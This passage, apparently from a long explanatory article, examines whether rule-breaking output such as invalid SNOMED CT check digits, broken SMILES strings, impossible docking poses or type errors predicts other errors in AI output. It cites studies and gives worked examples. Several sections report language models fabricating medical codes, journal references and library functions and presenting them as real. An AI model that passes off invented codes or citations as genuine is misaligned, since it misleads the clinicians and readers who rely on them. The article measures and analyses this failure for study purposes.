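| Lezgi | 701 | 7.1% | 57.3% | 62% |
| Natugu | 791 | 5.3% | 62.8% | 66% |
| Arapaho | 39,501 | 4.5% | 82.1% | 86% |
| Uspanteko | 9,774 | 4.0% | 78.6% | 82% |
| Tsez | 3,558 | 1.0% | 83.6% | 84% |
| Nyangbo | 2,100 | 0.4% | 87.4% | 88% |

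The model was less accurate in languages where it produced unknown labels more often, except that Arapaho and Uspanteko are in reverse order. The last column excludes unknown labels by dividing the share of correct labels by the share of known ones, which assumes that every unknown label is wrong. On this measure, the three weakest languages are the same and in the same order. The accuracy figures are all somewhat too low because the scoring counts everything after the first misplaced label as an error, but this is unlikely to explain a difference as large as the one between Gitksan and Nyangbo.

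In this case, violations do indicate that other labels are wrong, at least across languages. For Gitksan, both problems probably arise because 31 sentences are far too few to learn from. Anyone who knew the size of the training set would have expected poor results without counting the unknown labels. The figures also do not show whether, within one language, a sentence with an unknown label has more errors elsewhere.

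The check is a weak way to find individual errors in most of these languages. In Nyangbo, for example, about 13% of labels were wrong but only 0.4% were unknown.

Some unknown labels were also right. GlossLM correctly labelled one Gitksan word as "police", an English loanword absent from the training data, and a Tsez word as "rough". Labels for meanings do not form a closed list, so these labels were wrongly rejected. Grammatical labels come much closer to forming a closed list. When the model wrote "PST.UW" for a Tsez past tense that linguists abbreviate as "PST.UNW", a lookup would have correctly rejected it.

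### How a check digit works

Unlike words, medical codes often include a rule designed to expose mistakes. SNOMED CT, an international catalogue of medical concepts, gives each concept a number, such as 233604007 for pneumonia. According to SNOMED International's *SCTID Representation*, nobody can infer anything about a concept's meaning from its number, so a model has to memorise it or look it up. The first six digits identify the item, the next two (00) show that it is a concept from the international edition, and the last is a check digit calculated from all the others.

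SNOMED International's *Check digit computation* describes the procedure, which the mathematician Jacobus Verhoeff devised in the 1960s. The procedure uses two tables. The first replaces each digit with another, depending on its position. The second combines two digits into one, in the same way that rotations and reflections of a regular pentagon combine. The order of the digits matters in the second table, so 1 combined with 5 gives 6, but 5 combined with 1 gives 9.

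The program starts with a running value of 0 and works from right to left. At each position it replaces the digit, then combines the running value with the replacement to get the new running value. A valid code gives a final value of 0.

| Position from the right | Digit | Replacement | New running value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 9 | 5 |
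| 5 | 6 | 3 | 7 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 7 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 8 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

At position 1, for example, the first table replaces 0 with 1, and the second combines the running value 7 with that 1 to give 6. If the code ended in 8 instead of 7, the running value would finish at 1 and the check would fail.

The procedure detects any error in one digit and any swap of two neighbouring digits. SNOMED International estimates that it misses 2% to 3% of the errors people make when copying numbers. That estimate does not apply to invented codes, which may not resemble any real code. For any first eight digits, exactly one of the ten possible last digits brings the running value to 0. If a model chose the last digit at random, the code would therefore pass one time in ten.

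Even an exact rule like this can reject real items if someone broke it in the past. LOINC, a catalogue of laboratory tests and other measurements, uses a simpler check digit, and its documentation (LOINC, 2023) lists 14 genuine codes that fail the check.

### Fabricated codes in hospital records

*Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (Born, Kambhatla and colleagues, 2026) tested how often language models invent SNOMED CT codes. The study used 272 hospital discharge summaries, 68 of them for the test, and three models: Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Stronger models have since replaced all three. A code counted as fabricated if it did not exist in the March 2025 US edition of the catalogue.

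Each model did the task in four ways. In the first, the researchers marked the phrases in the summary and the model only had to supply the codes. In the second and third, the model also had to find the phrases, quoting them in one version and giving their exact character positions in the other. The fourth used retrieval-augmented generation: the model found the phrases, a search program suggested five existing codes for each, and the model picked one.

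Without retrieval, 11% to 19% of the codes in the output did not exist. Counting each distinct code only once raises the range to 19% to 55%, because the models repeated many of the real codes but used most of the fabricated ones only a few times.

Nearly all the fabricated codes also broke the format rules. The share was 96% to 99%, depending on the model and the task, calculated from Born and colleagues' figures for distinct codes. Their conclusion gives roughly a third, which does not agree with their tables. The main fault was the check digit, which was wrong in more than 99% of cases in most settings. In one version of the task, 27% of GPT-5.2's fabricated codes also had errors in the two digits before the check digit.

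This is the reverse of the Greek result. The models had learned what a SNOMED CT code looks like, but not how to calculate its last digit. The calculation follows a fixed rule, but the rule can't be seen in the codes themselves, and a model that writes a code from left to right would have to work through all the earlier digits before writing the last one. A quick check is very effective against inventions when its rule is hard to learn from examples.

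The failure rate is higher than random last digits would produce. When the researchers supplied the phrases, 34.1% of Claude Opus 4.6's distinct codes were malformed. Random last digits would have produced one well-formed invention for every nine malformed ones, or about 3.8% of distinct codes, but only 0.4% were well formed and nonexistent. One possible explanation is that most of the missing well-formed inventions happened to match real codes for other concepts, which would make them existing but wrong. The true number of invented codes would then be slightly higher than reported, and neither the check digit nor a lookup would identify the extra ones as invented.

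A lookup needs more than a list of numbers. In the tasks without retrieval, about 4% to 5% of the distinct codes had once been valid but were no longer in use. These codes have correct check digits and are still in the catalogue, so the program has to check their status too. Other codes came from extensions to the catalogue made by particular organisations, such as the UK's National Health Service. A language model's own judgement can't replace the lookup. Lee and Lindsey (2024), in *Can Large Language Models abstract Medical Coded Language?*, mixed fake diagnosis codes with genuine ones and told eight models to name only the genuine ones. Seven of the models never left out a fake.

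### What the fabricated codes had in common

Born and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.04) between how common a concept was and how often the models fabricated a code for it. If fabrication were a sign of difficult input, we would expect more of it for rare concepts. The models fabricated codes slightly more often for more specific concepts, but that correlation (0.09) corresponds to less than 1% of the variation.

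All three models still had trouble with the same phrases. Most of the phrases with the highest rates of fabrication were short abbreviations that doctors write constantly, many of them from blood tests, such as MCV (the average volume of a red blood cell) and RDW (the variation in that volume). When the researchers supplied the phrases, the 100 with the most fabrication all had a valid code, so gaps in the catalogue don't explain the fabrication.

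The model could break the rule without misunderstanding the phrase. GPT-5.2 was told to use SNOMED CT but sometimes gave a LOINC code instead. For MCV, it occasionally gave 787-2, the correct LOINC code. At other times it gave a LOINC code for tumour size, which breaks the same rule but also shows that it misunderstood the abbreviation.

Fabrication was also so common that finding one invented code would reveal little about a whole document. The test summaries contained 24,087 annotated phrases, or about 354 per summary. At a rate of 14%, a model would fabricate around 50 codes in an average summary, and practically every summary would contain at least one. To tell which summaries were worse, a hospital would have to compare the share of fabricated codes in each, and the study does not report that comparison.

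### Were the real codes right?

Many of the codes that remain after removing the fabricated ones were also wrong. The figures below are for the version of the task in which Born and colleagues supplied the phrases. The last row follows from the first and third.

| | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codes that did not exist | 13.6% | 14.3% | 19.3% |
| Existing codes that were right | 52.4% | 34.8% | 48.1% |
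| All codes that were right | 45.3% | 29.8% | 38.8% |
| Share of wrong codes that a lookup would catch | 25% | 20% | 32% |

A lookup catches every fabricated code but at most a third of the wrong ones. After the fabricated codes are removed, 48% to 65% of the remaining codes are still wrong.

The fabrication rates also do not rank the models correctly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 invented the most codes, but when it gave a real one, it was right considerably more often than GPT-5.2. Three models are too few to establish a general pattern, but they show that a model that invents fewer codes is not always more accurate.

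These accuracy figures are probably too harsh. The researchers work for Emtelligent, a company that sells a competing system, and they used that system to revise the correct answers. They acknowledge that this favours their product. The scoring also required an exact match, so a code for an adverse reaction would be marked wrong if the correct answer was an adverse reaction to a drug. When they gave partial credit for similar meanings, the models' scores on another measure rose from 7–12% to 30–40%. A more lenient standard would count fewer codes as valid but wrong, and so raise the share of errors that a lookup catches.

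Retrieval almost eliminated invented codes. GPT-5.2 produced none, and the two Claude models produced one each. But precision with retrieval was only 16% to 20%, compared with 68% to 72% when the models quoted the phrases and supplied codes from memory. A hospital that chose the system with fewer invented codes would therefore have chosen the less precise one.

It is less certain that retrieval made the codes worse. Another measure, the overlap between the characters that the model and the answer key assigned to each concept, rose from 5–9% to 12–15% with retrieval. The precision figures without retrieval are also hard to reconcile with the rest of the study. GPT-5.2 supposedly found and coded 45% of the annotated phrases on its own, but chose the right code for only 30% when the researchers pointed the phrases out. The scoring may have given partial credit for finding a phrase even if its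 code was wrong. By either measure, though, output with practically no invented codes was still mostly wrong.

The quality of the search makes a large difference. de Almeida, de Camargo and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Medical Codes Selectors*, had 33 models choose codes for 437 Brazilian clinical expressions from lists of search results. The codes came from a much smaller catalogue for primary care, with about 1,300 categories. Most models returned valid codes, and 28 of the 33 scored above 0.8 on F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. Taking the first search result scored 0.80, so most of the accuracy came from the search. Models that choose from a list of real codes will rarely invent one, whether the list is good or bad.

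### Fabricated references

A reference to a scientific article gives its authors, title, journal, year, page numbers and usually a DOI, a permanent identifier that leads to the article online. A model can invent the entire article or get details of a real one wrong, so references make it possible to compare these two kinds of error.

In *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (2023), Walters and Wilder compared short literature reviews that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote on 42 topics. According to the summary by Linardon, Jarman and colleagues in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* (2025), GPT-3.5 fabricated 55% of its references, and 43% of its real ones contained substantive errors. For GPT-4, the figures were 18% and 24%. GPT-4 had lower rates of both fabrication and error, as one would expect if both depended on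 how much of the literature a model had learned.

Linardon and colleagues repeated the exercise in June 2025 with GPT-4o and six reviews on mental health. GPT-4o fabricated 35 of 176 references (20%), and 64 of the 141 real ones (45%) contained at least one error. The fabrication rate was close to GPT-4's, but the error rates are not directly comparable because the later study counted any wrong detail, including a wrong DOI.

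A DOI has no check digit, so the obvious test is whether it leads anywhere. GPT-4o supplied DOIs for 33 of the fabricated references. Only 12 of them failed to work. The other 21 led to real articles on unrelated subjects, so a program that tested only whether the DOI existed would have missed nearly two-thirds of these inventions. (The names of software packages have a similar weakness, because somebody can register an invented name later.)

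A better program would compare the title in the reference with the title of the article that the DOI leads to. It should catch all 33 fabricated references with a DOI, but it would also flag 51 of the 135 real references with a DOI, because their DOIs are wrong. Of the 84 flagged references, 39% would be fabricated, compared with 20% of all references with a DOI, a lift of about 2. Whether the other 51 are false rejections depends on the purpose of the check, since their DOIs are wrong but the articles exist and a reader could find them by title.

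Each of the six reviews is a separate output, so they also allow a small test of whether inventions in an output are a sign that the rest of it is unreliable. For each disorder, one review was a general overview and the other covered digital treatments. The last column below excludes the fabricated references.

| Review | References | Fabricated | Real references with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
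| Depression, general | 35 | 3% | 24% |
| Depression, digital | 33 | 9% | 50% |
| Binge eating disorder, general | 36 | 17% | 40% |
| Body dysmorphic disorder, digital | 17 | 24% | 46% |
| Body dysmorphic disorder, general | 31 | 32% | 86% |
| Binge eating disorder, digital | 24 | 46% | 38% |

The review with the fewest invented references also had the fewest errors among its real ones. But the review with the most invented references, on digital treatments for binge eating, had the second-lowest error rate. The rank correlation across all six reviews is weak, at about 0.26, and some of the error rates are based on as few as 13 real references.

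Grouping the reviews by disorder makes the link look stronger. Fabrication rose from 6% for depression to 28% for binge eating disorder and 29% for body dysmorphic disorder, while errors in the real references rose from 36% to 40% and 71%. (The abstract gives a much lower error rate for body dysmorphic disorder, but only the detailed figures add up to the study's total.) Linardon and colleagues chose the three disorders because researchers have published a great deal about depression and much less about body dysmorphic disorder, so a shortage of literature could plausibly cause both problems. Binge eating disorder fits this explanation poorly, because its reviews had nearly five times the fabrication rate of those on depression but only a slightly higher error rate in their real references.

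## Are chemically invalid molecules a sign of poor samples?

Six literature reviews are too few to show whether inventions and other errors tend to occur together. Chemistry offers much larger samples, because a small model can generate a million molecules and free software can check them all in minutes. But a request for new drug-like molecules has no single right answer, and researchers usually judge quality by how closely the whole batch resembles real molecules.

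### How a string fails

In SMILES notation, each atom is a letter, "=" is a double bond and "#" a triple one. Parentheses enclose a branch, and a pair of matching digits joins two atoms to close a ring. Aspirin, for example, is

CC(=O)OC1=CC=CC=C1C(=O)O

where the two 1s turn six carbon atoms into a ring. Chemists can also write such a ring in lower case, as c1ccccc1, to mark it as aromatic, meaning that its atoms share some electrons around the whole ring.

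*Representation of Molecules by Sequences of Instructions* points out that any mismatch in the paired digits or parentheses makes the whole string invalid. Other faults are chemical, such as the fifth bond on the middle carbon of C#C=C. *What Does a Chemical Language Model Know About Molecules?* (2026) mentions that an aromatic carbon is sometimes written as "C" instead of "c", a mistake that also occurs in databases. In c1ccccC1, this leaves five aromatic atoms, which cannot all pair up into double bonds because their number is odd.

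RDKit checks molecules for chemical faults in a step called sanitisation. According to *PoseBusters* (Buttenschoen, Morris and Deane, 2023), this step uses a molecule's bonds, charges and aromatic rings to test whether its electrons can be drawn in a standard diagram (a Lewis structure) that gives the atoms full outer shells.

Different kinds of model tend to make different mistakes. In *How to Make Large Language Models Generate 100% Valid Molecules?*, about half of the invalid strings from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a stray parenthesis, and 22% had an atom with too many bonds. *UnCorrupt SMILES* (Schoenmaker, Béquignon and colleagues, 2023) examined a million strings from each of four specialised generators. For three generators, 5% to 10% of the strings were invalid, mostly because of chemical errors. For the fourth, a variational autoencoder, which decodes molecules from points in an abstract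 space, 89% were invalid, with more grammatical errors.

SELFIES is an alternative notation in which every sequence of symbols decodes to a valid molecule. The decoder reads one symbol at a time and keeps track of how many more bonds the last atom can form. For example, [F][=C] asks for a fluorine atom with a double bond to a carbon. Fluorine forms only one bond, so the decoder draws a single bond and the result is fluoromethane, a real gas. With SMILES, as *SMolLM* (2026) notes, the model has to learn these rules itself. With SELFIES, a model can still ask for something impossible, but the decoder corrects it and leaves no trace. (Constrained decoding also removes the visible violation.)

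### Invalid strings are unlikely strings

Many chemists have treated invalid strings as a defect and designed notations and models to prevent them. *Invalid SMILES are beneficial rather than detrimental to chemical language models* (Skinnider, 2024) tested whether preventing them improves the results. The study used 180 small models, half trained on SMILES and half on SELFIES versions of the same molecules. For the main comparison, each model learned from 100,000 molecules in ChEMBL, a database of biologically active compounds, and then generated 500,000 strings.

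The SMILES models produced valid molecules 90.2% of the time and the SELFIES models 100% of the time, but the new molecules from the SMILES models were more like the training molecules. The main measure of similarity was the Fréchet ChemNet distance, which uses a neural network to turn each molecule into a list of numbers. The distance is small if the lists for two sets of molecules have similar averages and vary in similar ways. The SMILES models also did better with smaller and larger training sets, with a second database, and with transformers, the type of network behind current language models, instead of an older type.

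To find out why, Skinnider compared the losses of valid and invalid strings. A string's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so less likely strings have higher losses. Invalid strings had higher losses in all six of RDKit's error categories. They were also longer, and every extra character adds to the loss, but their loss per character was higher too. *Bridging the Plausibility-Validity Gap by Fine-Tuning a Reasoning-Enhanced LLM for Chemical Synthesis* (2025) reports a related pattern in a chemistry model, whose strings were valid more often when its written reasoning expressed more confidence.

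An unlikely string can still be good, so Skinnider also ran an experiment on the SELFIES models. The SELFIES software limits how many bonds each element can form. Skinnider first raised the limit for carbon from four to five, a version called "Texas SELFIES", and then effectively removed the limits by setting them all to 999. Only the decoding changed, not the models, so some strings now produced impossible molecules, which Skinnider identified with RDKit and discarded.

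The remaining molecules resembled the training set more closely with Texas SELFIES than with the normal rules, and most closely with no limits. This is causal evidence that discarding invalid outputs gives a better batch than forcing them to be valid. The improvement was larger for models that generated more invalid strings, but removing the limits made no statistically significant difference (p = 0.17) for models trained on GDB-13, a computer-generated list of about 975 million small molecules.

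The improvement has two possible explanations. The strings that needed correction may have been poor samples from the start, as their high losses suggest, or the correction may have spoiled them. The corrected molecules had too few aromatic rings and too many rings of other kinds. We would expect this if the decoder often turned a double bond into a single one, since a ring that loses a double bond usually stops being aromatic. The experiment does not separate the two explanations, but either one is a reason to discard the strings.

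Discarding invalid molecules takes little computing time. RDKit can parse a million strings in about 7.5 minutes on one processor. If 90.2% of strings are valid, a chemist who wants a million valid molecules has to generate about 1.11 million strings.

### A poor sample from a good model

An invalid string from a single model is a sign of a poor sample. But the share of invalid strings can be misleading when comparing models, because about one in ten of the SMILES models' strings were invalid and those models still produced the better batch.

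Skinnider found that the advantage of SMILES over SELFIES was larger where the SMILES model wrote more invalid strings, with a correlation of 0.77. This does not mean that more invalid strings make a better model, because the comparison is between SMILES and SELFIES models trained on the same molecules. If training data are scarce, both may be poor, and the SELFIES model may suffer more because its decoder has more strings to correct.

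Most of these tests also measured how closely the molecules resembled real chemistry, not whether they were correct. One of Skinnider's tests did have correct answers. Skinnider started with the mass of a natural compound that the model had not seen, took all the generated molecules with that mass, and ranked them by how often the model had written them. The true structure ranked first more often for models that could write invalid strings than for models that could not.

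*How to Make Large Language Models Generate 100% Valid Molecules?* includes another test with right answers, in which GPT-4 had to write a molecule from its description. In SMILES, 89.9% of its answers were valid and 28.0% were exactly right. In SELFIES, after a program had deleted any symbols that do not exist in the notation, all of the answers were valid but only 17.9% were right. The notation may not be the only reason for the lower accuracy, since GPT-4 had probably seen far less SELFIES than SMILES in training.

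### Does validity predict the right reaction?

Retrosynthesis means working backwards from a molecule to starting materials that a chemist could make it from. A model usually gives a ranked list of suggestions. *ConfRetro* (Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several models on about 5,000 reactions. It used RDKit to check validity and a "round trip" to check correctness. In the round trip, a second model predicts what the suggested materials would produce, and the suggestion passes if the prediction is the original molecule. The last column of the table divides the round-trip figure by the validity figure, which gives the pass rate among valid suggestions if both figures cover the same suggestions.

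| Model | Valid, first suggestion | Round trip, first suggestion | Valid, top ten | Round trip, top ten | Round trip among valid, top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConfRetro | 99.8% | 90.7% | 97.0% | 69.0% | 71% |
| Retroformer | 99.2% | 78.9% | 96.7% | 57.2% | 59% |
| RetroPrime | 98.9% | 79.6% | 92.5% | 40.4% | 44% |
| Graph2SMILES | 99.4% | 76.7% | 74.9% | 34.9% | 47% |

For first suggestions, ConfRetro was best on both validity and the round trip, but the other three models ranked in opposite orders on the two measures. Graph2SMILES's suggestions, for example, were valid more often than RetroPrime's but passed the round trip less often.

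Validity and round-trip accuracy rank the four models in the same order over the top ten suggestions. They agree partly because an invalid suggestion cannot pass the round-trip test. When only valid suggestions are counted, Graph2SMILES, a quarter of whose suggestions were invalid, moves ahead of RetroPrime in round-trip accuracy.

The choice of measure also matters. The second model can make mistakes, so a successful round trip doesn't prove that a reaction works. If a suggestion counts as right only when it matches the recorded starting materials, Graph2SMILES beats RetroPrime on first suggestions by 52.9% to 51.4%. That standard is strict, because chemists can often make a molecule in more than one way. With validity rates this close to 100%, a difference of half a percentage point is a poor guide to which model is more accurate.

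Versions of ConfRetro with some parts missing allow a more controlled comparison. The plainest version included the recorded materials in its top ten suggestions for 82.7% of the reactions, and 95.6% of its suggestions were valid. Adding two of the three parts raised accuracy to 87.8% but lowered validity to 94.2%.

Within a single model, validity is more informative. Among Graph2SMILES's valid suggestions, those in first place passed the round trip 77% of the time, compared with only 47% for those anywhere in the top ten. Suggestions further down the list were therefore wrong more often even when they were valid, and they were also invalid more often. This fits Skinnider's finding, since a suggestion's place in the list depends on the probability the model gives it.

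### Two notations, the same hard cases

*Transformer-based molecular fragment prediction using SMILES and DeepSMILES representations* (Kothari, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compared two models with the same design but different notations for molecules, SMILES and DeepSMILES. DeepSMILES is a variant of SMILES that needs only closing parentheses and one number per ring, so it has no pairs to mismatch. For each of 1,689 drug molecules, the models had to name the fragment that a scoring program had rated most promising for binding to a particular protein.

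The SMILES model gave valid answers 43.5% of the time, and the DeepSMILES model 54.2%. The researchers scored each answer by its Tanimoto similarity to the right fragment, which is the number of structural features the two molecules share divided by the number that at least one of them has. Although the notation affected how often answers were valid, the valid ones were about as good in either notation, with average scores of 0.67 for SMILES and 0.66 for DeepSMILES.

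The two models often failed on the same molecules. Both gave invalid answers in 588 cases, compared with about 440 if their failures had been unrelated. The DeepSMILES model's answer was invalid 61% of the time when the SMILES model's answer was invalid, and 26% of the time when it was valid. Some inputs were evidently hard in either notation, and this kind of common cause makes a violation informative. Unfamiliar fragments are probably one reason an input was hard. With invalid answers counted as zero, the SMILES model's average similarity was 0.33 for fragments in its training data and 0.04 for other fragments.

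Invalid answers were also less similar to the correct string, with an average text similarity of about 0.60, compared with 0.83 for valid answers. The error that makes a string invalid accounts for some of this gap, but a stray parenthesis, for example, changes only one character. Kothari and colleagues nevertheless describe most of the invalid answers as near misses that captured much of the fragment.

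### Are repaired molecules as good as the rest?

If an invalid string is almost correct, a small repair should recover a good molecule. Repair is also a nearly fair test of whether invalidity signals a poor sample, because the repaired molecule is no longer marked down for being invalid.

Schoenmaker and colleagues trained a model to translate invalid strings into valid ones. They made about 1.3 million training pairs by damaging valid strings. The best version repaired 62% to 95% of the invalid strings, depending on which generator produced them.

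For the three general-purpose generators, the repaired molecules were about as similar to the training set as those that were valid from the start. Average similarity to the nearest training molecule was 0.41 for repaired molecules and 0.39 for initially valid ones, and a score for physical and chemical properties was 0.80 compared with 0.75. Only the match in core structures was worse, at 0.30 compared with 0.40, and it varied widely between generators. The fourth generator was meant to produce molecules that bind to one protein. Its repaired molecules were less like known binders than its initially valid ones, with a property score of 0.46 compared with 0.64.

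This seems to conflict with Skinnider's result, but the repair methods differ. The SELFIES decoder applies a fixed rule, whereas the repair model was trained on a large database of drug-like molecules and may have biased its repairs towards ordinary chemistry. That would make repairs look good for a general-purpose generator and bad for a specialised one.

The program in *How to Make Large Language Models Generate 100% Valid Molecules?*, named SmiSelf, makes smaller changes and does not learn from data. One of its examples is a broken version of aspirin:

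CC(=O)OC1=CC=CC=C1=C(=O)O)

The last parenthesis is unmatched, and the extra "=" after the ring gives two carbon atoms five bonds each. SmiSelf drops the parenthesis and converts the rest to SELFIES, whose decoder turns the extra double bond into a single bond, producing aspirin.

Comparing the scores before and after repair shows how good the repaired molecules were. The table gives figures calculated this way for the description task and for a second task, in which GPT-3.5 wrote 100 molecules from each of three classes used to make plastics. For the second task, the table includes the three runs with more than ten invalid strings.

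| Task | Measure | Valid at first | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description, GPT-4 | Exactly right | 31% | 2% |
| Description, GPT-4 | Similarity to the right molecule | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Description, GPT-3.5 | Exactly right | 16% | 2% |
| Description, GPT-3.5 | Similarity to the right molecule | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| Acrylates | In the right class | 83% | 83% |
| Chain extenders, with grammar rules in the prompt | In the right class | 98% | 86% |
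| Isocyanates, with grammar rules in the prompt | In the right class | 92% | 48% |

In the description task, an invalid string was a strong warning. Repaired molecules were almost never right, although they still had much in common with the right answer. Some of the difference must come from the repair, because a program that deletes a stray parenthesis cannot determine where the branch should have ended. When Schoenmaker and colleagues put a single fault into a valid string, their model recovered the original molecule about 70% of the time. A similar loss would reduce GPT-4's 31% to about 22%, far above 2%. The comparison is loose, since the programs differ and real faults are probably harder to undo than artificial ones.

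Providing a description of the intended molecule did not help much either. When GPT-3.5 received the descriptions along with GPT-4's invalid strings, it made most of the strings valid, but the share of exactly right answers stayed at 28.0%.

The acrylate results show that a violation can also be uninformative. Only 23 of the 100 strings were valid, but after SmiSelf repaired the other 77, they belonged to the right class just as often as the valid ones. The model could evidently produce the right kind of molecule but often wrote it incorrectly. Both GPT models are several generations old, so these rates are weak evidence about current systems.

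*ChemFixer* (2025) describes a way to get better training data for repairs. It collects the invalid strings that a generator produces while learning to reproduce known molecules, so each real error is paired with the correct molecule.

### Impossible positions in three dimensions

Docking programs predict how a drug molecule sits in a protein. Such a prediction is known as a pose, and researchers can compare it with the position measured in a crystal. The usual score is the root-mean-square deviation,

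RMSD = √[(1/N) × Σ |xᵢ − yᵢ|²],

where xᵢ and yᵢ are the predicted and measured positions of atom i, and N is the number of atoms. A pose normally counts as accurate if its RMSD is below 2 ångströms, a little more than the length of a typical bond between two carbon atoms.

Buttenschoen and colleagues' PoseBusters software tests whether a pose is physically possible, whatever its RMSD. One group of checks tests whether the molecule has the same atoms and bonds as the one the program was supposed to dock, and whether any part of it has flipped into its mirror image. A second group covers the molecule's shape. Bond lengths and angles may be at most 25% outside their normal range, the atoms of an aromatic ring must lie within 0.25 ångströms of a flat plane, and the estimated energy may be at most 100 times the average for 50 other shapes of the same molecule. The last group covers the molecule's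 surroundings, for example by requiring that no more than 7.5% of its volume overlap with the protein.

Many of these rules have a chosen cut-off, so they are not strictly hard constraints. But the cut-offs are generous. The energy rule rejects only one measured structure in each of two reference sets, so false rejections should be rare.

In 2023, Buttenschoen and colleagues found that no AI docking program outperformed conventional ones once poses had to pass these checks. But in *PoseX*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 23 methods and found that the best AI methods were ahead. Conventional programs, which calculate physical forces, still passed the checks consistently but were less accurate. In 718 tests of putting a molecule back into the protein it came from, the conventional program Glide succeeded 47.9% of the time, compared with 78.0% for the AI method SurfDock after relaxation,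 a correction that shifts the atoms slightly to lower the energy.

Before relaxation, nearly half of SurfDock's poses failed one of the checks because an atom was too close to the protein. Most of these poses cannot have been far from the measured position, provided that relaxation did not turn many inaccurate poses into accurate ones. After relaxation, at most 22% of all poses were more than 2 ångströms away, and even if all of those had failed the check, they would make up only about half of the failures. The failing poses could still have been inaccurate up to about twice as often as SurfDock's poses in general, so these figures do not rule out a link between failing the check and being inaccurate.

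Relaxation removes most collisions between atoms, but it cannot turn a mirror-image molecule back into the right one, because that would require breaking bonds. AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's structure predictor, sometimes produces the mirror image. Its rival Boltz-1x applies physical rules while it generates a pose. Boltz-1x passed the checks more often than any other AI method, but it was not the most accurate. When the programs had to find the binding site themselves, in a protein whose shape had been measured with a different molecule bound to it, Boltz-1x succeeded 64.4% of the time and AlphaFold 3 68.8%.

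For the newest models, accurate poses are almost always valid too. Dobles, Jovic and colleagues (2025) report in *Pearl* that their company's model came within 2 ångströms in 85.9% of cases on one benchmark, and in 85.2% with a pose that also passed PoseBusters. On a second benchmark, the figures were 85.1% and 84.7%. These counts are generous because one good pose out of five was enough for success, so a pose that passed could hide one that failed. Still, if accurate poses from such a model rarely fail the checks, a failed check is a much stronger sign of a misplaced molecule than it was for SurfDock before relaxation.

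## Do type errors and invented functions predict other bugs?

As with docked molecules, researchers can check generated code in two separate ways. A type checker reads a program without running it and reports errors such as calls to functions that don't exist. Test cases then show whether the program gives the right results. If programs that fail the type check also tend to have other bugs, a check that takes a second or two could replace some of the testing.

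### What a type checker infers

Every value in a program has a type, such as text, number or list, and each operation accepts only certain types. Consider five lines of Python:

```python
def average(values: list[float]) -> float:
    return sum(values) / len(values)
marks = [12.5, 14.0, 9.5]
best = max(marks)
print(average(best))
```

Line 1 declares that `average` takes a list of decimal numbers, which Python calls floats, and returns one float. The checker works out the other types itself. The list in line 3 contains floats, so `marks` is a list of floats, and `best`, its largest item, is a float. Line 5 passes `best` to a function that needs a list, so the checker reports an error. If you ran the program anyway, Python would stop inside `average`, because it can't add up the items of a single number.

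The checker doesn't test whether the average is calculated correctly. If line 5 used `marks` instead of `best` and line 2 multiplied instead of dividing, the program would pass the check and print 108.0 instead of 12.0.

Type declarations like those in line 1 are optional in Python, and Python ignores them when it runs the program. Without them, a checker has nothing to compare `best` with, so it accepts line 5. Many libraries also provide only loose type information for their functions. For example, NumPy's function for drawing random items needs a one-dimensional list and fails if given a list of pairs. Its type information does not mention dimensions, so the checkers tested in *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues, 2026) cannot detect the mistake.

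TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types, is stricter. Its compiler checks the whole program before converting it to JavaScript, and in strict mode it reports an error for any parameter whose type it can't determine. In *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, Mündler, He and colleagues (2025) had open models write TypeScript. On average, 94% of the compilation errors were type errors and 6% were syntax errors, such as a missing bracket.

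A type error can be nearly harmless. In one of Mündler and colleagues' examples, the model CodeLlama 34B had to write a function that checks whether some text is a whole number. Its code converted the text to a number and then passed that number to `parseInt`, which accepts only text in TypeScript. The compiler rejects the program, although plain JavaScript would have converted the number back to text and kept running. When the researchers blocked type errors during generation, compilation errors fell by more than half, but the number of correct programs rose by only 3.5% to 5.5%.

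*Hallucination Inspector* (2026) describes a program that detects invented functions by checking code against a list of real functions from the official Android specification. The list includes the functions each class inherits, so checking a call such as `setUsage(int)` takes a single lookup.

In Python, the available features depend on which software is installed. Miranda-Pena and colleagues give four examples of "imaginary" features, but three of them are real in other settings. `tf.Session` was part of the first version of TensorFlow, and older versions of scikit-learn included `sklearn.externals.joblib`. The package `numpy_indexed` exists but was not installed on the test computer. Such errors suggest that a model learned from old code or guessed wrong about what was installed, which is little reason to doubt the rest of its program.

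### Do flagged programs fail more often?

Miranda-Pena and colleagues used two standard type checkers, Mypy and Pyright, to check programs written by Claude 3, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and three small open models. The programs were answers to three sets of problems that require software libraries. DS-1000 covers data science, ODEX consists of short requests in four human languages, and BigCodeBench involves 139 libraries. Much stronger models have since replaced all six, so the error rates are a poor guide to current systems.

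They counted a library feature as imaginary if the program stopped with one of four kinds of error, such as a missing module or an argument of the wrong type. Pyright flagged 14% to 85% of the programs that stopped this way, depending on the model and the problem set, and Mypy flagged 3% to 70%.

The researchers examined 600 cases by hand to estimate how much better such tools could become. They judged that a tool that does not run the program could catch at most 77% of the cases on DS-1000, 70.5% on ODEX and 48.5% on BigCodeBench. Some of the remaining errors depended on the program's input data, and others came from vague instructions or faulty tests.

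A tool can also flag a faulty program for a reason unrelated to its fault. In the same sample, at least one of the two tools flagged 19% of the ODEX cases, but only 4% for the right reason. On DS-1000, the figures were 57% and 38%.

The study also reports precision and recall for errors of every kind. That is enough to calculate lift, provided we know whether an "error" is a program that stops before it finishes or any program that fails its tests. The share of programs that a tool flags is

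share flagged = error rate × recall / precision.

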